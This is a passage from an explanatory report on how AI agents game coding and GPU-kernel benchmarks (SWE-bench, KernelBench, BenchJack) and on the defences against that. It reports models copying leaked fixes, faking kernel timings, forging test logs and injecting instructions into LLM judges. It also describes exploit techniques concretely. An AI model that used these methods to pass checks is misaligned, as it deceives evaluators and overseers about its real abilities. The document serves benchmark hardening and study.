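The second repair is to distribute new task images, the packaged snapshots of a sandbox that evaluators download and often keep for months. Correcting the program that builds the images doesn't change the copies people already have. IQuestLab used old images, and Jain notes that the SWE-bench images in Cursor's study also predated the fix. In another benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, the published images were clean, but the code for building them was not, so anyone who built a fresh set reintroduced the leak. CAIS has released a corrected set of SWE-Bench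 Pro images but warns that the official ones on Harbor may remain unpatched. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from sandboxes with and without the answers, and a reader can't tell them apart unless the evaluator states the image version.

The third repair is to restrict the agent's network access, which evaluators have done with varying strictness. CAIS blocks only five GitHub addresses. Jain blocks everything except listed package registries so that the agent can install software it needs. That is a reasonable compromise, but a registry may offer a later release of the project the agent is fixing, and Poolside had seen agents search registries for such releases. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control. Epoch AI allows no network access at all.

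Poolside found it awkward to block even GitHub, because installing the agent and running the tests both required access to the site. Dan and colleagues solve this by opening the network while the software prepares the sandbox, closing it while the agent works, and reopening it for scoring. While the network is closed, the sandbox can contact only the server that runs the model. They also switch off search tools that run outside the sandbox, which restricting the sandbox alone would not block. In their runs with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 tasks and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Closing the network prevented all of these contacts and downloads.

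Adams and colleagues argue that benchmark design alone cannot remove the deeper leaks, since an agent with network access will always find some published solution. That holds for tasks that need the web, but it seems too pessimistic for repairing old bugs. At least one system solved each of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the strongest solved 99.4% with the network closed.

But closing the network led to a new kind of cheating. When some agents could not download software that their patch needed, they made a fake version of it outside the patch, and the tests passed. Dan and colleagues now copy only the patch into a fresh image and score it there, so the fake is missing and the tests fail. They check separately for fakes inside the patch, which would be copied with it. Scoring in a fresh image also leaves behind any programs that were tampered with in the agent's sandbox. It would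 not by itself stop a patch from forging test results, which Wang and colleagues showed was possible in SWE-bench.

The last fix is to inspect the runs afterwards. Poolside is building LLM judges with written criteria for each known type of copying. Adams and colleagues report that the judges work well in early tests, but they can only detect types that have already been described. So Poolside also has people and agents read samples of transcripts to look for new types, and the agents have made some of its discoveries.

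The SWE-bench team tried an easier check that needs no transcript. Its script compares each submitted patch with the reference solution, ignoring comments, and counts a match if the patch contains every block of changed lines word for word (SWE-bench, 2025). Excluding one outlier, submissions to SWE-bench Verified matched on 6.7% of tasks on average and 13% at most. The team planned to question anyone whose submission matched on more than 20%. This threshold would catch wholesale copying but could easily miss a smaller leak. Copying 26 fixes word for word, enough to account for IQuest-Coder-V1's extra points, would raise the match rate by only 5.2 percentage points. An agent could also avoid a match by renaming a variable. One-line fixes might match by coincidence even if the agent hadn't copied them.

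The outlier, an agent called Honeycomb, matched the reference solution on 78.7% of tasks, far more than it had solved. Its developers had mistakenly uploaded 2,236 patches instead of 500, and the extra ones were probably reference solutions. Among the 500 patches that counted, 3.2% matched.

### When looking something up is legitimate

SWE-bench uses old bugs as substitutes for new ones. For such tasks, CAISI's definition of solution contamination suggests a practical test, which is whether a programmer could have found the same information on the day the issue was reported. Existing documentation, the source code of other libraries and the project's earlier commits pass this test. A later release of the project that contains the fix does not, even though installing it or adapting its repair is often the best solution in ordinary work.

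An agent's actions don't always show whether it cheated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines one suspicious behaviour as using the repository's history to reconstruct a future fix instead of deriving it from the current code. The evidence it lists includes viewing and searching the history, which programmers do every day. A judge that relied on those commands alone would flag honest agents, so it has to check whether the agent opened a later commit and used what it found. Pruning makes this easier, because an agent that searches a properly pruned history can't find the fix there.

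Tasks that need the web are harder to judge. Adams and colleagues describe a graphics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 for which their agent found smallpt, a small published program that inspired the task but was not its solution. They decline to call this cheating, since recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is a central skill in software engineering. In another task, the agent has to work out the player's moves from a video of the text adventure Zork. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, searched a speedrunning website for a written list of the commands. The evaluator cannot disconnect this task from the internet, because the agent has to download the video from YouTube. The date test doesn't help either, as a written list might already have existed when the task was set. The instructions would have to specify that the moves must come from the video.

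For SWE-Bench Pro, Poolside added a sentence to the prompt that forbids using online solutions or hints "specific to this task" and copying from other branches, tags or logs, but still allows general references. In early tests, the sentence reduced but did not eliminate cheating by a version of the model that was especially prone to it. Adams and colleagues also report that the Harbor team achieved large reductions on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by naming known ways of cheating. By contrast, a general request not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's tests of o3. An explicit rule also lets evaluators fairly penalise an agent that ignores it, because the agent can't have misunderstood what they wanted.

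Jain does not think every benchmark should cut off the web or the history. A test of how well an agent uses a real project's context may need both. In that case, the designers should decide what they want to measure and report the agent's access alongside the score.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that tests were faulty and that models had seen solutions in training. Better sandboxes could not have fixed either problem.

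The faulty tests rejected correct answers. Of the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three problems in a single pull request. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong patches, because such tests make a task easier to pass and OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 found hard. The audit is therefore not evidence that the tests reliably reject wrong answers.

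OpenAI began to suspect that models had memorised solutions when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django option that the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the option from around version 4.1, the release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 exchanges per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced details of the fix that could only have come from training. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's ID. Because GPT-5 could see the reference solutions and might have revealed parts of them, a separate judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

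The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a model that is better at programming but doesn't remember the fix fails. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026 because it estimated, in its second audit, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They corrected instructions that left out what the tests required, and a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each edited task from the new text alone. They discarded 33 tasks because the existing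 tests covered too little and they did not write new ones.

Some weak tests remained in the repaired benchmark. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 of its tasks and found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. In one patch, a security option that was supposed to block untrusted arguments blocked only the two used in the tests.

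## KernelBench: timing code that the agent wrote

SWE-bench scores a patch as pass or fail, but some benchmarks ask for code that does the same job faster. Their scoring functions have to run and time the agent's code, which makes it harder to draw a trust boundary. KernelBench, a benchmark of kernels for graphics processors (GPUs), is an example of what can go wrong.

A GPU has thousands of small processing units that work in parallel. A kernel is a program that runs on these units to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. AI models consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels make the models cheaper to train and run. Most researchers build their models in PyTorch, a Python library with ready-made kernels, and few people have the skill to write better ones.

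### From running time to score

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. In each task, the agent receives a working PyTorch program, the reference, and has to write a faster program that gives the same results. It usually writes this program in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs.

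The scoring function first checks correctness by running both programs on five random inputs and comparing the outputs. It accepts any output within a small tolerance because computers round fractions, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different total. It then runs each program three times to warm up and averages the time of 100 more runs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

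If the reference takes 10 ms and the kernel takes 8 ms, the speedup is 1.25. If the clock wrongly reports 0.001 ms for the kernel, the speedup is 10,000. KernelBench's main measure is the share of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above some threshold, usually 1, so both results count equally. In an average, the false result counts for far more. If 99 kernels have a speedup of 1.25 and one has a false speedup of 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 101, while the geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, is 1.37.

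Capping the reward limits the damage in a similar way. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a kernel-writing model by RL and gave the maximum reward, 3 points, to any correct kernel more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and PyTorch's optimising compiler. They chose this scheme because raw speedups favoured easy kernels and outliers. Under it, a false 10,000x speedup still gets the full 3 points, but no more than a real 1.1x speedup would.

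Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs are enough to establish correctness by running 100 generated kernels on up to 100 inputs each. They found none that passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is good evidence that five inputs catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they catch kernels that exploit something all the inputs have in common, such as their size.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

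In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels for KernelBench tasks. It published an archive of about 30,000 kernels, some with very large claimed speedups. One kernel had a claimed speedup of 150, but a user on X timed it again and reported that it was really 3 times slower, which is a speedup of about 0.33. Dai and colleagues cite the user's post as evidence of reward hacking.

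One flaw in the evaluation let a kernel pass while skipping some or all of the calculation. The scoring function ran the reference, stored the correct output in GPU memory and then released that memory for reuse. When a kernel requested memory for its own output, it could receive the same block with the correct answer still in it. Zhong and colleagues, who collected known KernelBench exploits, trace this one to a Sakana kernel for multiplying triangular matrices. o3 had searched the scoring program's memory for the answer, but this kernel only needed to leave its output unfinished. A system that keeps the highest-scoring kernels could select such a kernel even if the model had left the output unfinished by mistake.

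*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), Sakana's follow-up paper, reports false speedups of 50x to 120x on KernelBench. A newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13x on the first 200 tasks, but 1.49x once the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. The second average covers fewer tasks, so the difference is not an exact measure of cheating.

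Lange and colleagues also introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and the model's starting values and measures time in several ways, so a kernel has to work in more than one configuration. Some of their correct kernels were narrowly tuned. Those for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes they had not been optimised for, while one for a more complex block of an image-recognition model kept its speed advantage.

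Other researchers have had to clean the original archive before using it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If a review found gaming or no custom kernel, it rejected that entry and moved on to the next fastest.

### How exploits inflate a speedup

An agent can inflate its speedup by making the kernel's measured time too short, making the reference's time too long, or getting a wrong output past the correctness check.

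The most direct way for a submission to shorten its measured time is to replace the function that reads the clock, which Python allows. Every run can then appear to take no time. Other exploits move the work out of the timed period. A GPU works through queues called streams, and the main program adds work to a stream without waiting for the result. If the timer covers only the default stream, a kernel that puts its work on another one seems to finish almost at once. Zhong and colleagues, who developed CUDA-L1, another kernel-writing model, saw this in 82 of 250 runs. A submission can also return an object that looks like a finished output but does the calculation only when the scoring function compares it with the reference, outside the timed period.

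Some kernels calculate the answer during the correctness check and then stop calculating. Because KernelBench's timed runs often reuse the same input, a kernel can store its first answer and return it each time. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that filled in the right output on its first pass, but the recorded sequence that the timer replayed contained no work. Checks in that benchmark, which comes from NVIDIA, flagged 14.5% of agent submissions for reward hacking.

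An agent can also inflate the speedup ratio by slowing the reference program. In a task on averaging blocks of three-dimensional data, an agent found the reference program, which shared memory with the agent's code, and made it do useless matrix multiplications before every timed call. The reported speedup was 93,862. For a kernel that takes 0.1 ms, the reference would have to take more than nine seconds. Zhong and colleagues had told this agent to attack the scoring function and let it read the function's code. Agents that could not read the code made 49 attempts at the same task and never tried this.

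A subtler version of this exploit uses TF32, a mode on NVIDIA GPUs that multiplies matrices faster but less accurately. A submission can turn TF32 on for its own code and off before the reference runs, so that only the reference uses the slower mode. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in at least nine out of ten of the single-operation CUDA Agent results they sampled. Dai and colleagues had taken five precautions against reward hacking. They protected the scoring scripts from editing, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, tested five random inputs, synchronised and averaged the timing, and gave the agent no web search. None of these prevents a kernel from changing a setting that it shares with the reference.

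Whether using TF32 is cheating is debatable, since an engineer might reasonably accept the loss of accuracy, but the comparison is unfair either way if only one side uses it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) lets the PyTorch baseline use TF32 too and adds hidden correctness tests. With these changes, GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested wrote code that was faster than PyTorch on average at any difficulty level.

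The correctness check has weaknesses besides memory reuse. If the agent's program runs first and overwrites the shared input with zeros, the reference also calculates on zeros and the two outputs agree. Some tasks have answers that an agent can predict without calculating anything. For example, the average squared difference between two lists of a million standard normal random numbers typically differs from 2 by only about 0.003, so a program that ignores its input and returns 2 would usually pass with a tolerance of 0.01. In other tasks, the correct output is so close to zero that a program can pass by returning zeros.

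METR's filters removed 43 KernelBench tasks for problems of this kind. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, repaired most of the faulty tasks instead of deleting them, but kept some redundant operations that also occur in real models. A kernel that skips a step with no effect on the result is faster and still correct, and a good engineer might skip it too. For such a task, the designers have to decide whether noticing the redundancy is part of the test.

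Other submissions avoid the task of writing a kernel that does the computation, but don't falsify the time or the output. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that, during training, some of GPT-5's submissions called PyTorch's own operation, some added a kernel that only copied the result, and some defined a kernel but never used it. A scoring function that checks only speed and correctness can't distinguish these from a real custom kernel, so a person or another program has to inspect the code. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects submissions that contain no CUDA kernel or leave all the work to ready-made libraries.

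### Which defence stops which exploit

Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench with an automated loop in which one language model attacks the scoring function and another repairs it. The hardened scoring function combines several defences, and other kernel benchmarks have similar ones.

**Separate processes.** The reference runs in one process and the agent's kernel in another. The kernel can no longer slow the reference, change its precision setting or overwrite its input, and it does not share the memory pool that holds the correct output. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* offers a simpler fix for memory reuse alone, keeping the reference's output in memory until the check is over.

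The processes may still share files. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an averaging task. The submission replaced the saved correct answers with zeros and then returned zeros. After a repair, the next attack read the saved answers instead, and the one after that altered the reference program. The final version runs the agent's kernel under a restricted user account before the correct answers exist, and keeps the reference program where that account cannot change it.

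**Trusted copies of system functions.** The process that runs the kernel may also need to read the clock or compare results. The scoring function therefore saves the original versions of the functions it needs before it loads the agent's code, and later uses only those. This defeats a submission that replaces the clock function. Lin and colleagues instead check whether the important timing functions are still at the same memory addresses after the run. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, rejects any run in which the timing tools are no longer trustworthy.

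An agent's code might still find the saved copies by examining the program that called it, so Zhong and colleagues' version also blocks such inspection. A more thorough solution is to measure from outside the process that runs the agent's code. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy tools in separate processes, and Zeng and colleagues time the kernel with an external profiler.

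**Detection of disguised outputs.** The scoring function accepts only standard PyTorch tensors and rejects any subclass. This stops outputs that delay the calculation until the comparison, and it would also have stopped the object that o3 used to fool METR's equality test. The function has to check for the exact type because Python's usual type check, `isinstance`, also accepts subclasses.

**Synchronised timing.** The scoring function waits for work on every GPU stream to finish before it stops the clock, so a kernel gains nothing by moving its work to another stream. Lin and colleagues also count the program's threads to catch work that continues in the background on the CPU.

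**Unpredictable inputs.** If the agent's code can predict the random inputs, it can prepare the answers in advance, so Zhong and colleagues' version draws the random seed from a source the code cannot guess. Inputs also have to change between timed runs, as the averaging task showed. One submission gave correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during timing, so the repair checked the output of every timed run. The next submission calculated one correct answer and returned it every time, which passed because the input never changed. The next repair supplied a fresh input for each run. Each input took up about 8 GiB, so the scoring function had to create and delete them one at a time.

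New random inputs do not help when the correct output is always close to 2. Fixing this requires inputs from a different distribution, or a different task. KernelBench v0.1 offers a wider choice of distributions but still uses the standard normal distribution by default. Dai and colleagues discarded training tasks whose outputs barely changed from one input to the next.

Tighter tolerances leave less room for low-precision shortcuts, but a tolerance that is too tight rejects kernels that only round differently. Lin and colleagues ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs and set their tolerance at 1.25 times the absolute tolerance needed to cover the variation in its results. They allow lower precision inside a kernel if its output stays within that limit.

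### Checking results against the hardware's limits

All these defences target known exploits, but a physical limit can catch an impossible result even when nobody knows how the agent produced it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms but can overlap with the arithmetic, so any measurement below 0.138 ms must be wrong.

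SOL-ExecBench builds this limit into the score. If *L* is the shortest possible time, *B* the time of an already optimised baseline and *K* the kernel's time, the score is

(*B* − *L*) / ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the physical limit scores 1. With a baseline of 10 ms and a limit of 5 ms, a kernel that takes 8 ms scores 5/8, or about 0.63. A false reading of 0.001 ms is below the limit, so it triggers an inspection instead of earning a high score. Slowing the reference during the run doesn't raise the score, because the baseline is fixed beforehand. However, a false reading of 5.5 ms would still score 0.91 without triggering an inspection, because it is above the limit.

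Lin and colleagues therefore also use an LLM judge to read every submission's code before it runs, and people review any kernel that is about to become a new baseline. The Stanford developers recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits have kept appearing after they patched the old ones.

### A defence that rejected honest kernels

PyTorch's load_inline function compiles CUDA code written inside a Python file. KernelBench's instructions use it in their example, and it is the standard way to submit a custom kernel. To find the file it has to compile, load_inline examines the code that called it. The defence against snooping in Zhong and colleagues' hardened version blocked this kind of examination, so the scoring function rejected legitimate kernels along with the exploits.

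The loop did not detect the problem because the researchers had tested each repair only with the reference program to save time on KernelBench. That program is ordinary PyTorch code and never calls load_inline, so it kept passing. When the researchers tried real submissions for a matrix multiplication task, the final scoring function rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The original scoring function had accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 90% of Claude's.

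Another defence had a similar fault. It ran each timed call in a new thread to expose work hidden in the background. Some of Opus's kernels set up their own connection to NVIDIA's mathematics library, and the connection stopped working when the next call ran in a different thread.

To repair both faults, the researchers showed a language model the scoring code and an honest kernel that the code had rejected, and asked for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. The model relaxed both defences. The pass rates for honest attempts rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the known exploits still failed. None of those exploits had used the feature that load_inline needs, so blocking it had shut out honest kernels without stopping any of the exploits.

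SOL-ExecBench bans multiple streams, which prevents agents from hiding work in them but also rules out kernels that use them legitimately to do several things at once. Lin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the large calculations in language models usually gain little from multiple streams.

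## BenchJack: an audit of ten agent benchmarks

The flaws in SWE-bench and KernelBench were found one at a time, usually after an agent had exploited them. In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, searched for such flaws in eight well-known agent benchmarks. Its program solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, told Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that many agent benchmarks ignore design stages that traditional software development explicitly included.

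In May, Wang and colleagues published a fuller study of ten benchmarks and presented BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to find exploits in a benchmark before anyone tests a model on it.

### Forged test results in SWE-bench

SWE-bench applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in a container, then saves the test output to a log. A program outside the container reads the log and determines whether the task is solved.

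That program reads only the log, and everything that writes the log runs inside the container, where the patch can add files. The patch can therefore add the settings file mentioned earlier, which makes the test tool report failures as passes. Wang and colleagues' version was nine lines long and worked on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the log would show a pass even when a test correctly failed.

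SWE-Bench Pro had a similar weakness. The program that extracts results from its log was in the same container as the agent's patch, so the patch could replace the program. BenchJack passed all 731 tasks this way.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. The examples below come from the benchmarks before any repair.

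| Flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the agent's own container, so the agent can replace programs that the tests need | Run the scoring function elsewhere and copy only the agent's work to it |
| Answers shipped with the task | NetArena, a benchmark of network management, publishes 5,000 questions together with their answers | Keep the answers out of the sandbox and unpublished |
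| Running agent-supplied code in the evaluator | AgentBench's database tasks execute the agent's answer as Python code | Read the answer as plain data and reject anything in the wrong format |
| Instructions planted for an LLM judge | WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, pastes the agent's answer straight into the judge's prompt | Mark off the agent's text and compare the verdict with rule-based checks |
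| Weak string matching | WebArena accepts many answers that merely contain the expected word, so a list of likely answers can pass | Require an exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in scoring logic | FieldWorkArena checks that the agent has sent a message, but not what the message says | Make every path through the scoring code check the answer |
| Trusting output the agent controls | FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, reads the final score from a folder the agent can write to | Recompute the result where the agent cannot alter it |
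| Excessive permissions | One AgentBench container has administrator rights and control over the host computer's other containers | Grant only the access that the task needs |

Several classes overlap, so the counts per class are rough. For example, the paper puts the SWE-bench exploit under trusted output in its overview, under shared environment in its list of examples, and under both trusted output and scoring logic in its detailed results. The classes are more useful as a list of places to look for flaws, since each suggests a different repair.

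Excessive permissions rarely make a benchmark exploitable on their own, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an answer that the scoring function executes as code could also take control of the host computer, because the container's permissions allow it. The exploit that Wang and colleagues built only altered scores.

### Attacks on LLM judges

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the agent's answer as one piece of text. If nothing marks where the answer begins and ends, an agent can write part of its answer to look like instructions for the judge, which security researchers call prompt injection.

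*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests it on language models that grade students' work, with five short instructions added to the student's answer. One tells the grader that the marking scheme now awards full credit. Another redefines the reference answer so that any response counts as correct, and a third replaces the question with a trivial one. Of the other two, one orders the grader to give full marks and the other recasts it as a lenient teacher. These hand-written attacks serve as a baseline for automated ones, which search for more effective wording. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, traces the automated approach to an attack called JudgeDeceiver.

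Some attacks contain no instruction. The review describes "master keys", superficial inputs that judges reward although they contain no real reasoning. It attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the given answer, and reports that larger models do this more. So a designer can't assume that a more capable judge will be harder to fool.

When Wang and colleagues repaired WebArena, they limited the length of the text that reaches the judge, put it between labelled tags, removed any copies of the closing tag from it and required the verdict in a fixed form. These changes make it harder to pass off an answer as part of the judge's instructions, but the judge still reads the answer and could accept a false claim in it. More generally, they advise giving the judge specific facts extracted from a run instead of the whole transcript. They prefer scoring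 functions that follow fixed rules wherever the task allows, because these avoid prompt injection altogether.

### Thirty questions for benchmark designers

The Agent-Eval Checklist turns the eight classes into 30 yes-or-no checks for designers to make before release. Six concern isolation, such as whether the scoring code runs outside the agent's container. The rest cover handling of the agent's output (four checks), LLM judges (five), answer matching (five), scoring logic (three), permissions (five) and adversarial testing (two). For adversarial testing, someone should read the scoring code and consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input, and someone should attack the whole process from setup to score.

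*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already proposed a checklist, applied it by hand to ten benchmarks, and found relative errors of up to 100% in estimates of agents' performance. That checklist covers the validity of tasks and results more generally, while the Berkeley list focuses on what an agent could exploit.

One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns empty responses. It should score zero on every task, and any task where it scores more has a gap in its scoring logic. A similar test, using an agent that immediately gives up on every task, would have exposed a flaw in OSWorld. About 30 OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so, but the scoring function did not require a reason, so this agent would have passed all of them.

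An agent that does nothing scores zero on SWE-bench, because at least one test in every task fails until someone fixes the bug. Running such an agent therefore doesn't reveal that results can be forged, so designers also need to try active attacks. They can start with an agent that writes to every file it can reach, or one that makes the scoring function crash.

### How BenchJack builds an exploit

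Working through 30 questions by hand takes time, and designers would have to repeat it for every new version of a benchmark. BenchJack uses a coding agent to do this work in three stages. The study used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code and finds the program that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files and any LLM judges. It maps the trust boundaries and lists every task so that it can later identify which ones a flaw affects.

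In the second stage, the flaw scan, the auditing agent decides whether each of the eight classes of flaw is present, absent or uncertain, and cites the file and line. It also records each flaw's severity and the tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help find easily recognised patterns, such as a call that executes text as code, but they are poor at finding logic errors.

In the third stage, exploit construction, the agent writes an exploit, runs it, examines the tasks the exploit failed and tries again. A high score proves that the suspected flaws are real.

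The exploit has to follow rules that keep it close to an ordinary run. It must start the benchmark in the official way, leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run begins, and use the standard agent software or something no more powerful. Scripted replies stand in for the model and may use only the information and actions available to a model. BenchJack then has the coding agent review the exploit against these rules.

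Wang and colleagues report 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks and a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits passed about 90% of the tasks or more. The AgentBench exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603. In OSWorld, one check ran text from the agent's virtual machine as code on the scoring computer, where an exploit could overwrite the other scores. All 369 tasks passed, compared with 73% in April.

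Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, so their number is a poor measure of how much an agent could gain. Shared environments were less common than many other flaws, but they often exposed every task.

Some of the exploits appear to stretch the rules. In WebArena, the scripted replies stood in for both the agent and the LLM judge, because the benchmark sent both kinds of request to the same address. In a real evaluation, the agent would have to persuade a separate judge. For some other WebArena tasks, a substitute website displayed the content that the scoring function expected. The exploit for MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, downloaded the original data and reconstructed the test labels, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. These cases cast doubt on the exact scores for the two benchmarks,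 but not on the SWE-bench result, whose exploit needs only an ordinary patch.

BenchJack can also miss flaws. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) compared BenchJack's scan with their own auditing tool on exploits from recorded runs. They counted an exploit as found if the scan had identified every kind of flaw in its chain. BenchJack found 23% of the chains on Terminal-Bench 3, 25% on SkillsBench and 94% on ClawsBench, whose tasks closely resemble one another. Their tool found between 77% and 100%. The comparison favours their tool somewhat, because they switched off BenchJack's exploit construction and translated its findings into their categories. Even so, a clean report from BenchJack is weak evidence that a benchmark is secure.

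Other auditing tools look mainly for faulty tasks, which often make an agent look worse than it is. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which compares each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task required chemical structures in a text notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names. Auditing 50 tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15.

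Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, between 58% and 71% of the tool's findings matched repairs that the maintainers had made independently, depending on how strictly a match is defined. Some of the other findings were real faults that the maintainers had not covered, so the tool's precision is probably higher than these figures. A benchmark could pass this kind of audit and still accept forged results, because its instructions, solution and tests can be consistent with one another even when the agent controls the log.

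### One round of repairs, then three

A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws. The original exploits mostly stopped working, but a BenchJack audit of the repaired versions found new exploits for all ten. The table shows the share of tasks that each exploit passed. The Terminal-Bench figures come from detailed results on 241 tasks, although the paper's overview lists only 89.

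| Benchmark | Before repair | New exploit after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | not tried |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | not tried |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | not tried |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | not tried |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | not tried |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | not tried |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% | below 10% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | below 10% |
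| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | 0% |

Several repairs failed because they blocked one form of the exploit without limiting what the agent could do. In SWE-bench Verified, the repaired scoring function rejected patches that contained certain settings files, so the next exploit put its code in an ordinary part of the project that loads during testing. SkillsBench, a coding benchmark, deleted suspicious programs only below a certain size, so larger ones got through.

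In Terminal-Bench's more sophisticated repair, the scoring function surrounded the test output with random codes that the agent could not guess, and ignored everything outside them. But the agent had administrator rights in the container, so it could replace the program that ran the test script. The replacement wrote forged results between the codes.

Wang and colleagues chose four benchmarks for two more rounds because the first repairs had worked relatively well there. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that three rounds would have worked on the other six. BenchJack could no longer find an exploit in WebArena or OSWorld, but that doesn't prove that none remain.

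The patching experiments measure how many tasks an exploit can pass, but not whether honest solutions still pass, and some repairs probably reject them. In OSWorld, the scoring function now gives zero on any task where the expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine. This stops the agent from forging the answer, but it also fails an honest agent. An agent that immediately and correctly recognises an impossible task fails too, because it must now take three other actions first. SWE-bench Verified now rejects patches to some standard configuration files, which a legitimate bug fix may have to change. Part of the fall shown in the table may therefore come from tasks that nobody can pass any more. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by checking each repair with an honest attempt.

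### Does a misplaced trust boundary need redesign?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst flaws are "design choices to be undone" and that changing the scoring code alone cannot fix them. In their experience, the best predictor of a lasting fix was whether the data the scoring function reads comes from a process, container or user account separate from the agent's.

Their results mostly support this. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro have similar tasks and began with similar exploits, but the repairs to Pro went much further. They moved the program that reads the log out of the container, made the working folder read-only, sent the results to a separate folder and cut off the network. After one round, the exploit passed 23% of tasks on Pro, against 80% on Verified. On Pro, it passed 171 of the Python tasks (64%), where agent-supplied code could still print false results into the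 log, and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. The repairs to Pro amount to a partial redesign, so the contrast between patching and redesigning a benchmark is less sharp than the paper suggests.

Two of the failures are poor evidence for the conclusion. FrontierSWE's real container images were unavailable during the new audit, so most tasks ran in nearly empty substitutes. Several test scripts crashed before the repair could take effect, leaving in place a score that the exploit had already written. In MLE-bench, the repair correctly moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but an exploit could still recover them by matching the test data with public files on Kaggle.

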